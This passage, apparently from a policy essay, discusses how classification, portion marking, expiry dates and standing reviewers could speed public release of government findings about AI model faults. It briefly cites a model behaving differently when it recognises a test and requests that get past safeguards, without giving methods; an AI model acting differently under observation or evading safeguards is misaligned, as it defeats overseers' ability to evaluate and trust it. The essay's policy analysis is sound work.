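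An official therefore could not use either number to set a single release date for all findings, and would still have to put each finding through something like the four-step test for controlled sharing.

### Releasing knowledge early

The rules already allow much faster release. Because writers have to mark each portion separately, a report on a deceptive model could have an unclassified paragraph describing the deception and a Secret one giving the prompts that caused it. In fiscal year 2024 the appeals panel upheld a classification by the NSA but told the agency to mark the information in finer detail. Good marking makes release easier, but somebody still has to extract the unclassified paragraphs and publish them.

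Writing an unclassified version at the start would be better than waiting for declassification. The Obama administration's order already tells officials to do this where practicable. A tester who has just found a fault knows which details are dangerous, whereas a reviewer five years later has to work it out. The tester should write both the classified and unclassified versions and keep the same doubts in each. Officials wrote the public paper on Iraq's weapons separately from the classified one and lost some of the caveats. The tester's first unclassified version might report only that a model behaved differently when it recognised a test, how often it did so, and how sure the testers were.

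Classification should expire within months. An official could set it to end after 90 days, or after an event such as the repair of the fault or the release of a downloadable model with the same ability. Any extension should require a new written decision, as the Moynihan Commission wanted for secrecy beyond ten years. The finding would also need to stay in a separate document, because a report that combines secret sources takes the latest expiry date among them.

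A standing reviewer with a deadline could handle the cases that remain. The Tolman committee's reviewers, who were specialists from the project's own laboratories, handled about ten documents each in 1947. An AI reviewer could have 30 days to approve an unclassified version. Giving that reviewer the power to decide for every agency involved would avoid the referral loop. The order contains a precedent for release by default. When the National Declassification Center refers an old record to an agency and gets no final answer within a year, the agency loses its right to keep its part secret.

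Thirty days is short, and an overworked reviewer might let something dangerous through or refuse everything to be safe. Default release should therefore apply only to the unclassified version, never to a working attack, and the reviewer should be able to extend the deadline once by giving a reason. The government would also need to pay for the work. Of the 1,384 full-time equivalent staff who worked mainly on declassification in fiscal year 2024, only 48 did ad hoc reviews, while 390 handled automatic release. Software could help with some of the checking, and the State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables by June 2024. But old cables resemble one another, and a specialist would probably still need to review a new kind of fault in a model.

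### Can harmless fragments reveal a secret?

Security officials can object that several releases, each harmless alone, may together reveal something dangerous. One paper might describe the kind of request that gets past a model's safeguards, another the data used to train those safeguards, and a third how the model responds internally to such a request. An attacker could combine the three, perhaps with help from an AI model. This is why the rules let officials classify compilations of harmless items.

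The Tolman committee had the same worry about its own guide and recommended giving each reviewer only the relevant part, because the whole list gave an overall picture of the project. Manley described a related argument that naming the laboratory behind a result could reveal more than the result alone, by showing what the government was interested in. Others replied that a capable rival would see a result's value without knowing where it came from.

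The objection is strongest for details of a single system, such as the settings of one company's filters, and much weaker for a general finding that other laboratories can test on their own models. It is also easy to abuse, because an official can always imagine a missing piece of information that would make a harmless paper dangerous, and outsiders cannot check the claim. A reviewer who wants to withhold a finding on these grounds should have to name the other pieces and the secret they would reveal, at least in a classified note that a second reviewer can read.

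The standing reviewer could do this well, because she could keep a record of everything already released and compare each new finding with it. She should still be cautious with attack details, because an agency can reclassify released information only if it can reasonably recover it, which is practically impossible once a paper is online. Withholding a finding can also do harm, even though it looks safer because officials can reverse it later. If a finding loses half its value every six months, releasing it after two years would give researchers only a sixteenth of its original value.
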